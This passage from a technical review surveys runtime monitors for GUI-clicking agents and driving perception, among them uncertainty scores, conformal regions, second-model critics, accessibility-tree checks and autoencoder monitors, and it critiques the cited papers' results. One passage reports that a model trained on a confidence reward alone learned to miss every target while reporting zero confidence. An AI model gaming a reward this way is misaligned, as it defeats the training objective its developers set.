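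PACE is also less accurate when the agent makes few mistakes. Across eight agents, its mean AUROC was 0.84 on ScreenSpot-Pro but 0.75 on ScreenSpot-v2, where the agents made fewer mistakes. For MAI-UI-8B, it was only 0.60 on ScreenSpot-v2. Even the clicks with the best scores can be wrong. When the agents carried out only the best-scoring 5% of their clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro, EvoCUA-8B was right 97.7% of the time, but UI-TARS-7B-DPO was right only 40.5%.

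### SafeGround's calibrated threshold

PACE ranks clicks, but a developer also needs to know how many errors will get past a given threshold. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, choose the threshold to limit that number. Their method needs only the model's answers, not token probabilities.

The program asks for the same click ten times with random sampling and groups the resulting points into regions of the screen. If p_i is the share of region i, M the number of regions, and s₁ and s₂ the scores of the two leading regions, the uncertainty is

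U = 0.6 (1 − Σ p_i²) + 0.2 H(p) / log M + 0.2 s₂/s₁.

Suppose six clicks land on "Save draft" and four on "Submit". If each region's score is its share of the clicks, the three parts of U are 0.48, 0.97 and 0.67 before weighting, and U is 0.62. If the clicks split nine to one instead, U falls to 0.22.

To set the threshold, the developer runs the agent on screenshots with known targets. For each candidate threshold, the program counts the accepted clicks, n, and the wrong clicks among them, X. It then computes R, an upper limit on the true error rate, as the highest rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of X or fewer errors. It picks the most permissive threshold for which R is below the error rate the developer can tolerate. If none of the n accepted clicks is wrong, R is about 3/n, as in the calculation for glare, so an R of 1% requires about 300 accepted clicks.

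This limit applies only to a threshold chosen in advance. If a developer tries many thresholds on the same clicks and keeps the most permissive one that passes, a bad threshold is more likely to pass by luck. The developer should correct for testing many thresholds or check the chosen one on new clicks. In the SafeGround tests on ScreenSpot-Pro, the average error rate on new clicks still stayed below the target.

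The targets were very loose. The strictest in the main results allowed 34% of the accepted clicks to be wrong, and one of the six agents, GTA1-7B, met no target below 46%. The agents were right on only 41% to 52% of all clicks, and the uncertainty score detected their errors with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.82, so some errors got uncertainty scores as low as those of correct clicks. For the invoice agent, calibration would probably find no acceptable threshold, but the company would at least learn this before the agent made any payments.

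Wang, Fan and Wang also sent the doubtful clicks to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro. At the 34% target, this raised the accuracy of the agent Holo1.5-7B from 52.4% to 58.7%. Gemini alone scored 53.3%, so the combination beat both models, but it still got about four clicks in ten wrong.

### Training a model to rate its own clicks

Both methods leave the model as it is. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a model, HyperClick, to write a confidence c after every click. Training rewards the model for using the right format, for hitting the target, and for a confidence close to a target value C. The last reward is

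1 − (c − C)².

The confidence C that a click should get is 1 at the centre of the target and falls along a bell curve towards the edges. It is 0.61 halfway to the side edge, 0.14 at the edge, and 0 outside the target. A click just inside the edge still works but should get a confidence of only 0.14, so C partly measures how central the click is. Zhang and colleagues accordingly say that C isn't meant as a probability.

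The reward for hitting the target was essential. With the confidence reward alone, accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 fell to 2.1%, because a model can earn the full reward by missing every target and reporting zero confidence. Accuracy was 93.7% with all three rewards and 92.3% without the confidence reward.

HyperClick's expected calibration error on ScreenSpot-Pro was 0.249, compared with 0.481 to 0.631 for three other models. This is a large improvement, but its stated confidence and accuracy still differed by about 25 percentage points on average. A company that rents its model can't train it the way HyperClick was trained and has to choose among existing scores.

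### The ARGUS benchmark

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., June 2026) compares 27 methods of estimating uncertainty in a benchmark called ARGUS, using four open-weight agents and four datasets (16 combinations). It tests only eight of the methods on three commercial models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), because the others need token probabilities or internal activity, which these models don't provide.

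On the open agents, methods that use internal activity performed best in 13 of the 16 combinations, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89. Some were probes, and others measured how far the model's internal activity on a new click was from its activity on past correct clicks. The plain distance performed poorly, with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.58, but subtracting the distance to a general background distribution raised this to between 0.68 and 0.86. ARGUS doesn't include PACE, so it is unclear how PACE would compare on the same agent.

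Kumar and colleagues then asked whether a developer can choose a method on one system and use it on another. They ranked the methods by AUROC for each combination of model and dataset, then compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The mean correlation was 0.79 between datasets for the same model and 0.69 between different open models on the same dataset.

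The mean correlation between Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, and the commercial models was only 0.08, with a 95% interval of −0.22 to 0.37. The small number of methods doesn't explain the drop, because the correlation between open models was still 0.62 on the same eight methods. Across the 12 pairs of commercial model and dataset, the correlation ranged from −0.76 to 0.88. A developer who uses a commercial model therefore has to compare the methods on that model. In ARGUS, stated confidence ranked first in six of the 12 pairs, and the share of sampled clicks that landed close to the main click ranked first in the other six.

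The accuracy figures for the commercial models need more care. On ScreenSpot-v2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 45% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 45%, while the open agents scored 88% to 96%. The appendix gives several reasons why such figures understate what the models can do:

- Each model had a single attempt and no tools. GPT-5.4 was right on 36.7% of ScreenSpot-Pro under these rules, but reaches 85.4% when it can repeatedly crop and enlarge the image.
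- Kumar and colleagues shrank large screenshots to 1,568 pixels on the longer side for Claude, to fit the provider's limits.
- In about 10% of its clicks, Gemini mixed two coordinate systems, and the software rejected the result.

Formatting may also have affected the best uncertainty result. Gemini's stated confidence detected errors on ScreenSpot-v2 with an AUROC of 0.966. Of the 273 clicks scored, 148 (54%) had the maximum risk score, and 98% of those were wrong. Kumar and colleagues consider this a genuine signal. However, Gemini left out its confidence on about half of its calls, which is close to the share of clicks with maximum risk. If missing values were recorded as maximum risk, the score would partly be detecting malformed replies. This is worth checking before relying on the score.

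Newer models have since replaced all three. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as setting a new frontier in computer and browser use. In November, *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reported success on 93.5% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, using software that recaptures the screen after every action. The ARGUS rankings transferred poorly between the older models, so they may not hold for these systems.

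### Conformal click regions

Conformal prediction can draw a region around a click that contains the target with a chosen probability. Unlike a risk score, this region shows where the right button might be if the click is wrong. The method works with any model because it only needs a record of past errors.

Suppose a developer collects 19 clicks with known targets and measures the distance in pixels from each click to the centre of its target. Sorted, the invented distances are

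2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 15, 18, 22, 27, 34, 160.

For n calibration clicks and a tolerated miss rate α, *CAS* (2026) takes the kth smallest distance, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 clicks and α = 0.1, this is the 18th smallest, or 34 pixels. The agent then draws a circle of radius 34 pixels around each new click, and the circle contains the centre of the target at least 90% of the time.

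If the new click comes from the same conditions as the 19 calibration clicks, its distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 20th among all 20 distances. The chance that it is among the 18 smallest is therefore 18/20, or 90%. This guarantee holds whatever the shape of the errors or the quality of the model, but a bad model produces large circles. Raising the coverage to 95% requires using the 19th distance, which increases the radius to 160 pixels. Coverage of 99% would require a 20th distance, which doesn't exist, so the developer would need at least 99 calibration clicks.

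An agent could use the circle to check for nearby controls that would be harmful to click by mistake. If the circle contains the centre of "Save draft" and of no other control, the agent can click. If it also contains the centre of "Submit", the agent should hold the click, and might zoom in or ask the user.

The 90% is an average over all clicks, so the circles might contain the target for 98% of large buttons but only 70% of small icons. *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every kind of case without assumptions about the data. A developer can calibrate separately for payment buttons, but needs enough examples of them.

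The guarantee also fails when conditions change. Suppose an update doubles the zoom, which doubles every click's distance from its target. A radius of 34 pixels now covers only the clicks that used to be within 17 pixels, which is 14 of the 19. Coverage falls to about 74%, but the agent still treats the same circles as 90% regions. Blurred screenshots could also reduce coverage. The developer would notice only by checking new clicks against known targets.

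ARGUS tested such circles at 90% coverage. When the radius was fixed, it ranged from 132 to 269 pixels for the open agents on ScreenSpot-v2, and from 833 to 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro. A circle that large covers much of the screen and usually many controls, so a monitor that relied on it would stop almost every click.

Kumar and colleagues also varied the radius with an uncertainty score. This reduced the average radius for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro from 1,469 to 1,076 pixels, which is still far too large, although the best score detected that agent's errors with an AUROC of 0.88. For Gemini on the same benchmark, circles of fixed radius meant to cover 95% of targets covered 92.6%. The researchers suspect that the calibration clicks differed from the test clicks. The shortfall is small, but it occurred within a single benchmark, where conditions vary much less than between two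 versions of an accounting program.

### From single clicks to long tasks

All these results come from single clicks on mostly clean screenshots. Standard benchmarks show each screenshot once with one fixed instruction. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) argues that a model that has memorized where buttons usually are can therefore score as well as one that understands the layout. The results also don't show whether PACE rises when a screenshot is blurred or partly covered. No score computed from an outdated screenshot can reveal that a button has since moved.

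A click score also covers only the location of the click. If the model overlooks the word "disputed" and then finds "Pay" without difficulty, the click looks safe. Zhang and colleagues haven't extended their method to planning, which they consider even more important to a task's success.

If errors are independent, an agent that is right on 99% of its clicks has a 37% chance of making 100 clicks without a mistake. The share of tasks it completes may be much higher, because it can recover from many mistakes on an ordinary desktop. But the possibility of recovery also makes single steps hard to score. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that several actions may be right at any step of a long task, and therefore trains confidence to predict whether the whole task will succeed.

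An agent's prediction of whether it will complete a task can be very inaccurate while there is still time to act on it. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks stated a mean confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. Their mean confidence had fallen to 65% by the end, when an invoice agent might already have made the payment.

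## Monitors that stand outside the model

If a smudged 1 looks like a 7, the invoice agent's model may misread the amount with high confidence. An external monitor can catch this kind of error if it has evidence the model lacks or processes the same evidence differently. It might examine the incoming image, the model's output, the surrounding conditions or, on a computer, the software's description of the screen, but each option misses some failures.

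### Checks on the image and the operating domain

The simplest input monitors measure properties of the image itself. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their program computes four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It sets limits for each property that exclude the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. In use, the monitor rejects an image if any of its four values falls outside these limits.

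Noise and fog change these values, but an overturned lorry or a stale screenshot may not.

A second monitor in the same system checks the operating domain without using the image. It compares the aircraft's position and attitude, which GPS and inertial sensors could supply, with fixed limits, such as a roll angle of at most 10 degrees. Engineers can verify simple rules like these much more easily than a neural network. However, the rules cover only conditions that the system measures. The runway detector's domain excludes fog and rain, but the dataset had no weather records, so the monitor couldn't check for either.

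### How SelfOracle works

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. If it has learned only from normal driving, it should rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used this difference in a monitor called SelfOracle, which works in four steps:

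1. The camera image x goes into the autoencoder, which produces a reconstruction x′.
2. The program computes the reconstruction error e = (1/WHC) Σ (x − x′)², the mean squared difference over W × H pixels and C colour channels.
3. It averages the error over several consecutive frames, so that a single odd frame doesn't cause an alarm.
4. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold θ.

The developer sets the threshold θ by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. This requires no examples of crashes or bad weather. The threshold is the value that only a chosen share ε of normal errors should exceed. In one example, the fitted curve has shape 15 and rate 392, so the mean error is 15/392, or about 0.038. The threshold is then about 0.056 for ε = 5% and about 0.065 for ε = 1%.

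Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle on three driving networks in a simulator, with rain, snow, fog and darkness that were absent from the networks' training data. At ε = 5%, the best autoencoder gave a timely alarm before 405 of 526 crashes and departures from the road (77%). It raised false alarms in 12% of the safe three-second windows in the unfamiliar conditions and 4.6% of those in normal conditions. The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, which doesn't match its results. At ε = 1%, the false-alarm rate in normal conditions fell to 0.2%, but the detection rate fell to 56%.

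Performance hardly dropped when the alarm had to come six seconds before the crash. Stocco and Calzana warn that the test tracks may partly explain this. The tracks had some bad weather almost all the time, so an alarm at nearly any moment could count as an early warning.

The same method would be a poor check on the invoice agent's reading. A digit 10 pixels wide and 15 high covers 0.007% of a 1920 by 1080 screenshot, so a 1 that looks like a 7 would barely change the average error, and a new page layout would change it much more.

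### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

SelfOracle and the four image properties both detect unfamiliar images, which machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. A safety monitor has a different goal, which is to stop wrong answers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right,

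D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the correct one. An input on which the model is wrong is out of model scope, however familiar it looks.

One of their examples shows how much detecting changed images can differ from detecting errors. An image classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images and 80.4% after the same images were brightened. If half the images were brightened and a monitor flagged only those, it would catch 76% of the classifier's errors and miss the rest, which occur on ordinary images. About four in five of its flags would be false alarms.

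Guérin and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two classifiers. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that identified them perfectly. Its easiest case was images of kinds of object that the classifier had never learned, because every answer to them was wrong. Even then, it missed more than 7% of all errors in most tests. It missed more when the images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker.

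They also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether the monitors had to find unfamiliar images or the model's errors. A developer who picks the winner of an out-of-distribution benchmark may therefore not get the best monitor for finding errors. One easy improvement is to fit the monitor only on training images that the model gets right. For one simple monitor, this raised the average share of errors detected from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

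Dario and colleagues put operating-domain, out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope monitors into one framework and ran all three on the runway detector. The out-of-model-scope monitor records the range of the detector's internal features during correct detections and rejects an image if its features fall outside that range. Like a probe, this monitor belongs with self-uncertainty, and so do the confidence scores and ensembles that they also class as out-of-model-scope.

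They tested the monitors on 2,212 ordinary images, and the detector was wrong on 20.2% of them. The last column follows from their figures.

| Monitors | Errors caught (% of all images) | Correct results rejected (% of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Out of distribution | 4.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Out of model scope | 4.0 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
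| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught about half the errors, but they also rejected so many correct results that the error rate among accepted images fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Rejecting images at random would have left the rate at 20.2%, and the first two monitors did little better.

The out-of-distribution monitor was more useful on badly damaged images. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong 82% of the time, and the monitor rejected every image. In medium fog, it rejected 79% of the images, although the detector had read three-quarters of those correctly. Under a medium frosted blur, it caught only about one in six errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like theirs still reject too many good results for safety-critical use. They built simple monitors to illustrate the framework, so more advanced ones may perform better.

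### Checks on the output

Output monitors test whether the model's answers make sense. A plausibility check applies physical limits. If a car's perception software reports an obstacle at 60 m and then at 50 m a tenth of a second later, the obstacle would be approaching at 360 km/h, so at least one of the distances is probably wrong. A check for consistency over time looks for objects that vanish for a few frames or switch labels from lorry to road sign and back. Dario and colleagues note that such rules depend heavily on the application and on expert knowledge.

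These checks need an output to examine. If the camera never detects a stationary car, the software reports an empty lane in every frame, which is plausible and consistent.

A second sensor can reveal such a miss. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that compares objects found by a camera with objects found by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each list gives every object's type, size, distance and time of detection. The monitor uses the car's speed and steering angle to calculate the region that matters for safety, and ignores objects outside it and detections that are too old. It then looks for pairs of objects whose properties differ by less than set limits, and reports an inconsistency if an object has no partner.

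Aslam and colleagues tried this on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in three scenes. The monitor reported an inconsistency when only the lidar detected a wooden pedestrian inside the region. It reported none when the pedestrian stood outside the region, or when both sensors detected a traffic light. These demonstrations show that the logic works, but they don't measure how often the monitor misses an inconsistency or raises a false alarm.

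If both lists are empty, the monitor reports that they are consistent, so it cannot detect an object that both sensors miss. How often both miss an object depends on whether the sensors fail together. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 1% of objects. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss 1 object in 10,000. If the lidar misses half of the objects that the camera misses, perhaps because of fog, both miss 50 in 10,000. In the model car, both sensors also feed the same type of detection network, which could lead to both missing similar objects.

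A disagreement also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. The invoice agent has the same problem if a conventional text recognizer reads £1,150 and its VLM reads £7,150, but the agent can at least hold the payment.

### Predicting errors from the conditions

A context monitor uses the circumstances to predict whether perception will be reliable. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, based their predictions on the weather, the type of street and the time of day, along with image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur. They ran an object detector on 6,127 street photographs and recorded when it missed something. A learning algorithm then grouped similar conditions into "dataclouds", each with a typical example, and gave each group a rule that predicts whether detection will be reliable.

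The rules are fuzzy, which means that a photograph can belong to a group to a greater or lesser degree. For conditions o, the degree of membership is

μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖²/σ²),

where σ² describes how spread out the group is. Membership is 1 if the conditions match the typical example exactly, and 0.5 if their squared distance from it equals σ².

The algorithm found ten groups and predicted errors in two of them. One of the two was dark, low-contrast city streets on clear nights. An engineer can read such a rule and exclude those conditions from the operating domain, which is harder to do with the output of a neural network.

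However, the system caught very little as a runtime monitor. The table shows results for missed objects on new photographs within the resulting domain, as a share of all photographs.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Random flags | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |

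The fuzzy monitor had the fewest false alarms because it hardly ever raised a flag. It caught about 4% of the errors, while random flags caught about half. It caught none of the misses that could have led to a crash with a stopped car. According to the paper's abstract, the monitor improved safety more than existing ones, but these results don't support that.

Salvi and colleagues attribute the small gain to the domain, which already excludes the worst conditions. But the detector still missed something in about 41% of the photographs inside the domain, so the monitors had many errors left to catch. Small differences between monitors in the table are also unreliable, because errors caught and errors missed should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 40% to 47%.

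Even a better context monitor would give the same prediction for two photographs taken in the same conditions, although the detector might miss a car in only one of them. The method is therefore better suited to deciding when a system may run than to checking individual images.

### Monitors for screen agents

Most of these designs have a counterpart on a computer screen, but developers have measured only some of them.

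| Design | What it inspects | What it cannot detect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness check | the target area in a new screenshot | changes after the check | tests of stale clicks |
| Legibility check | size and contrast of the text | clear text that the model misreads | proposal only |
| Condition rules | zoom, software version, type of document | errors in conditions that are usually safe | proposal only |
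| Structure check | the interface's own description of its controls | mistakes in that description | task success with structured data; the cross-check is a proposal |
| Review before the action | the screenshot and the proposed click | hidden or outdated information | task success, agreement with people |
| Check afterwards | the new screen or the saved record | nothing in time to prevent the first error | agreement with people, undetected errors in office tasks |

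Su and colleagues use a small model as a freshness check, to detect whether the target button is still there. A simpler program could compare the pixels around the target in the old and new screenshots. It would miss a re-sorted payment queue if the "Pay" button in the third row still looked the same, so it should also compare the supplier's name and the amount.

*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* describes another agent design, which captures the window at full resolution 0.8 seconds after each action. The acting model then judges whether its own action worked, so the design has fresher evidence but no independent monitor. The capture would also miss a confirmation page that takes two seconds to load.

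A legibility check has to examine the image that the model receives, because a check on the original file would miss any detail lost when software shrinks the page. On an A4 page scanned at 200 dots per inch, 10-point type is about 28 pixels tall. Shrinking the page to 1,568 pixels on its longer side, the limit Kumar and colleagues used for Claude, reduces the type to about 19 pixels.

### Comparing the screenshot with the interface's structure

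Operating systems provide screen readers with an accessibility tree, which lists each on-screen control's role, name, position and state, such as whether a button is enabled. Web pages have a similar structure in their code. Before the invoice agent clicks, a program could look up the control at the chosen coordinates and hold the click if the control isn't an enabled button named "Pay". A blurred screenshot wouldn't affect this check.

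*TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) gives agents this information directly. The software uses the accessibility tree where it can, then text recognition, and the plain image only as a last resort. It rereads the interface after each action that changes something. With it, the Codex agent completed 50.0% of a set of Mac tasks, up from 41.1%. The gain was about 10 percentage points in applications with good accessibility data and under 6 in the others. These figures show that the structured data helped the agent, but they don't measure how many wrong clicks a separate check would catch.

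The accessibility tree can also be wrong. According to the *TACTILE* paper, some applications provide stale or misleading descriptions, and drawing areas and remote desktops may provide almost none. In one recorded task, reading the tree took between 0.24 and 0.85 seconds, long enough for the screen to change. The paper leaves stronger consistency checks between the tree, the recognized text and the image to future work. Even when the tree is accurate, the agent may be about to act on the wrong item, such as the "Pay" button of the wrong invoice.

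### A second model that reviews the action

A second VLM can judge a click before the agent carries it out. Many earlier reviewers rely on the agent's stated intention, so they may approve "click Pay" even if the coordinates are on "Cancel". *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan et al., 2026) presents HiViG, which draws a red cross on the screenshot where the click would land. The reviewer names the control under the cross, predicts what the click will do and compares this with the task. It labels the action "Good" or "Bad", and for a bad action it also gives an error type and an explanation that the agent can use to try again. The researchers hid the agent's stated intention in 30% of the training examples to make the reviewer look at the cross.

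HiViG raised Gemini-3-Flash's average success rate across web, phone and desktop tasks from 41.4% to 50.4%. An older reviewer, GUI-Critic-R1, lowered it to 36.1%, so adding a reviewer can make an agent worse. Part of HiViG's gain comes from the running task summary it also gives the agent. Success rates therefore don't measure how many wrong clicks the reviewer caught or how many right ones it rejected.

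The reviewer sees the same screenshot as the agent, so both can be wrong when the image is outdated or misleading. They may also share other weaknesses. In half of the experiments, the agent was Qwen3-VL-32B, which Lee and colleagues had also used to write the training examples for their reviewer, a smaller Qwen model.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) compares two reviewer models with human annotators on 200 steps. The model that reviewed proposed actions agreed with the annotators about 89% of the time, and the one that compared the screens before and after an action agreed about 90% of the time. Agreement alone is weak evidence, however, because if 90% of the steps were right, a reviewer that approved everything would also score 90%.

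Frequent reviews also produce many false alarms. Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, calculates that a reviewer that wrongly rejects 5% of good steps has a 72% chance (1 − 0.95²⁵) of wrongly stopping a 25-step task at least once, if its mistakes are independent. Abrich estimates that a typical office task has 15 to 60 actions, but only one to three of them change stored data. Reviewing only two such actions would cut the chance of a false stop to about 10%. For the invoice agent, the review at "Pay" would then also have to check that the earlier steps had opened the right invoice.

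### Checking the result

A monitor that runs after an action can compare the actual result with the intended one. *VisCritic* (2026) recommends this as the default because a monitor that runs beforehand has to predict the next screen. Its model compares screenshots from before and after the action, and if the score for success is too low, the agent can retry or go back. This works well when a menu fails to open, but after a wrong payment it can only limit the damage.

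The new screen may not contain the answer either, so *VeriCUA* (2026) argues that a verifier has to gather more evidence itself. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to turn on "Do Not Disturb". The agent's screenshots were inconclusive, but the verifier opened the settings, ran system commands and found that the task had failed. According to *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), letting this verifier make such read-only checks raised its accuracy on OSWorld-Verified from 84.7% to 92.9%. These verdicts are useful for training and audits, but they come at the end of a task, which is too late to prevent a wrong payment.

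Abrich uses checks before and after each action that changes data. Before the action, fixed rules test, for example, whether something covers the target and whether the amounts match the source documents. After it, the software inspects the new screen and, where necessary, reopens the saved record, reads it in a separate session or queries the database. The aim is to reduce silent errors, in which the agent reports success even though the record is wrong, missing, duplicated or unauthorized.

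In 16 business-software tasks, silent errors fell from five to none, and verified correct results rose from 11 to 13. In 52 runs of hospital administration tasks, silent errors fell from 61.5% to 1.9%, but verified completions also fell, from 38.5% to 11.5%. The system stopped 45 of the 52 runs and asked for a person, including 17 that the agent had done correctly. Abrich's company develops the system, and the business-software sample is too small to rule out chance.

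The second version of the paper also withdraws a result about duplicates. In the first version, agents without the system often saved a record twice after a crash, but the test had not let them read the text on the page. When Abrich repeated the test with the page text visible, no agent created a duplicate, with or without the system.

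## Direct comparisons of self-uncertainty and external monitors

A company that can afford only one monitor for its invoice agent needs to know whether a monitor based on the model's own uncertainty or an external one catches more errors. Comparing them requires running both on the same failures, because the errors in one test may be easier to detect than those in another. The fog and low-light results, for example, show how a model's own confidence behaves, but not whether an external monitor would have caught the same errors. Few studies run both kinds on the same failures, and the most detailed ones use small driving networks.

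### Ensembles and an autoencoder in a driving simulator

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout with the SelfOracle autoencoder on 265 failures in which a simulated car left the track. The car's network, DAVE-2, turns a camera image into a steering angle and was trained only on drives in sunshine. Some failures happened in extreme conditions, such as snow at night, and some in milder rain, fog or snow. Others happened in sunshine because an earlier study had deliberately introduced faults into the network, for instance through poor training data.

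The ensembles and dropout both measure uncertainty as the variance of the steering angles they give for the same image. The results are F3 scores, which combine precision P and recall R:

F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R).

The formula gives recall much more weight, because a missed crash is worse than a false alarm. The scores below are averages over alarms one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Source of failure | Dropout | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 10 | Ensemble of 50 | SelfOracle |
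|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather and light | 65–71 | 87 | 87 | 100 | 92 |
| Milder weather | 65–67 | 89 | 93 | 90 | 76 |
| Faults in the driving network | 89–90 | 93 | 95 | 93 | 57 |
| Average | 73–76 | 90 | 92 | 94 | 75 |

In extreme weather, the two smaller ensembles caught every failure, but only 42% of their alarms were correct. SelfOracle caught 95% of the failures, and 72% of its alarms were correct, which gave it the higher score. A developer who cared only about missed failures would rank the ensembles higher.

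SelfOracle did worst when the fault was inside the driving network, because the images then looked like its training data. It caught 82% of these failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead, compared with 81% to 87% for the ensembles. It probably reacted only once the car was near the edge of the road and the view had become unusual.

The ensembles' advantage on these faults has another possible explanation. The failures were recorded while existing networks drove, but an ensemble needs several networks, so Grewal and colleagues trained new ones and kept only those that could drive several laps without a mistake. As the paper describes it, these new networks then processed images from a drive that a faulty network had controlled. Their disagreement reflected their own uncertainty rather than the faulty network's, so in this part of the test the ensemble was closer to an external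 monitor.

The choice of thresholds also favours high scores. Grewal and colleagues tried five threshold levels for each method and reported the one that worked best on the test failures, whereas a developer has to choose a threshold before the failures happen. The researchers also tried 63 settings for dropout and 30 ensembles, but only one published configuration of SelfOracle.

The paper is also unclear about how the researchers measured false alarms. It says in one place that they counted them in normal, sunny drives, and in another that they measured precision in abnormal conditions. The 50-network ensemble's perfect score therefore doesn't show that it would avoid false alarms in fog that the car could handle.

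The test used only one lane-keeping network in one simulator, at about 30 mph (48 km/h). Each network takes 4.7 MB, so a desktop computer can run 50 of them at once, but it couldn't run 50 large VLMs.

### A different result from the same collection

Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) used the same collection of simulator recordings in *MARMOT* and got a very different ranking. When the driving network had a fault, they built the ensemble from ten networks with that fault, which is a fairer test of self-uncertainty.

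Their own monitor, MarMot, changes the camera image slightly and runs the driving network again. If the image is mirrored, for example, the steering angle should be reversed. With s the original angle and s′ the angle for the mirrored image, the uncertainty is

u = |−s − s′|.

If the network steers 0.20 to the right on the original image and 0.05 to the left on the mirrored one, u is 0.15. Another version increases the contrast, which should leave the angle unchanged. Ayerdi and colleagues call MarMot a black-box method because it doesn't read the network's internal activity. But it relies on the acting network's repeated predictions, so it belongs with self-uncertainty.

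| Monitor | Weather failures caught | Faulty-network failures caught | AUROC, weather | AUROC, faulty network | False alarms in normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 100% | 79% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 17% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 26% | 22% | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Dropout | 17% | 46% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 20% |
| MarMot, mirrored image | 54% | 43% | 0.75 | 0.54 | 20% |
| MarMot, higher contrast | 17% | 88% | 0.52 | 0.94 | 20% |

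The ensemble's AUROC of 0.42 on faulty networks is below chance. Ten networks trained on the same bad labels may agree on the same wrong angle, so their disagreement reveals little. The contrast test did best on these failures, perhaps because a poorly trained network is more sensitive to small changes in the image.

Shared faults can't explain the ensemble's poor result in bad weather, because its networks weren't faulty in those tests. The scoring probably explains part of it. When Ayerdi and colleagues evaluated MarMot, they counted an alarm raised at any time during the drive up to the failure. The fog, rain or snow was present from the start, so an autoencoder could succeed just by detecting the weather. Grewal and colleagues required an alarm within a few seconds of the failure. Ayerdi and colleagues also used a different threshold, set 10% above the highest score from a sample of normal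 driving.

They then repeated the comparison with a small physical rover that followed coloured tape around two indoor circuits. The type of autoencoder that had caught every weather failure in the simulator caught only 9% of the failures caused by disturbing the camera image on one circuit and 10% on the other. The best of the other autoencoders caught 17% and 27% of these failures, the ensemble 31% and 37%, and MarMot's mirror test 35% and 65%. The mirror test caught every failure caused by faulty networks on both circuits, while the first type of autoencoder caught none.

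The mirror test was also the most likely to stop the rover unnecessarily. In another set of recordings, the disturbances were mild enough for the rover to complete its lap, but the mirror test still raised an alarm in 8% to 53% of them, depending on the circuit and the type of disturbance. The ensemble raised no alarms when the disturbance was in the image or the surroundings, but its false alarm rates were 13% and 43% when the disturbance was a fault in the network. Testing on ordinary laps alone would have shown a false alarm rate of at most 10% for either monitor.

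### Robots that fail erratically or calmly

Some robots now run on networks that plan short sequences of movements from camera images. These networks can fail in ways that need different monitors. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, a system that combines a form of self-uncertainty with an external monitor.

The self-uncertainty part, STAC, uses the overlap between plans. A robot might plan eight movements, carry out four and then plan eight more. The last four of the old plan cover the same moments as the first four of the new one. STAC samples many versions of both plans, measures the distance D between the two distributions, and adds up the distances over the run:

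η = Σ D(old plan, new plan).

It raises an alarm if η exceeds a threshold that most successful runs stay below. This catches a robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, but not one that consistently places an object in the wrong spot, because that robot's plans all agree.

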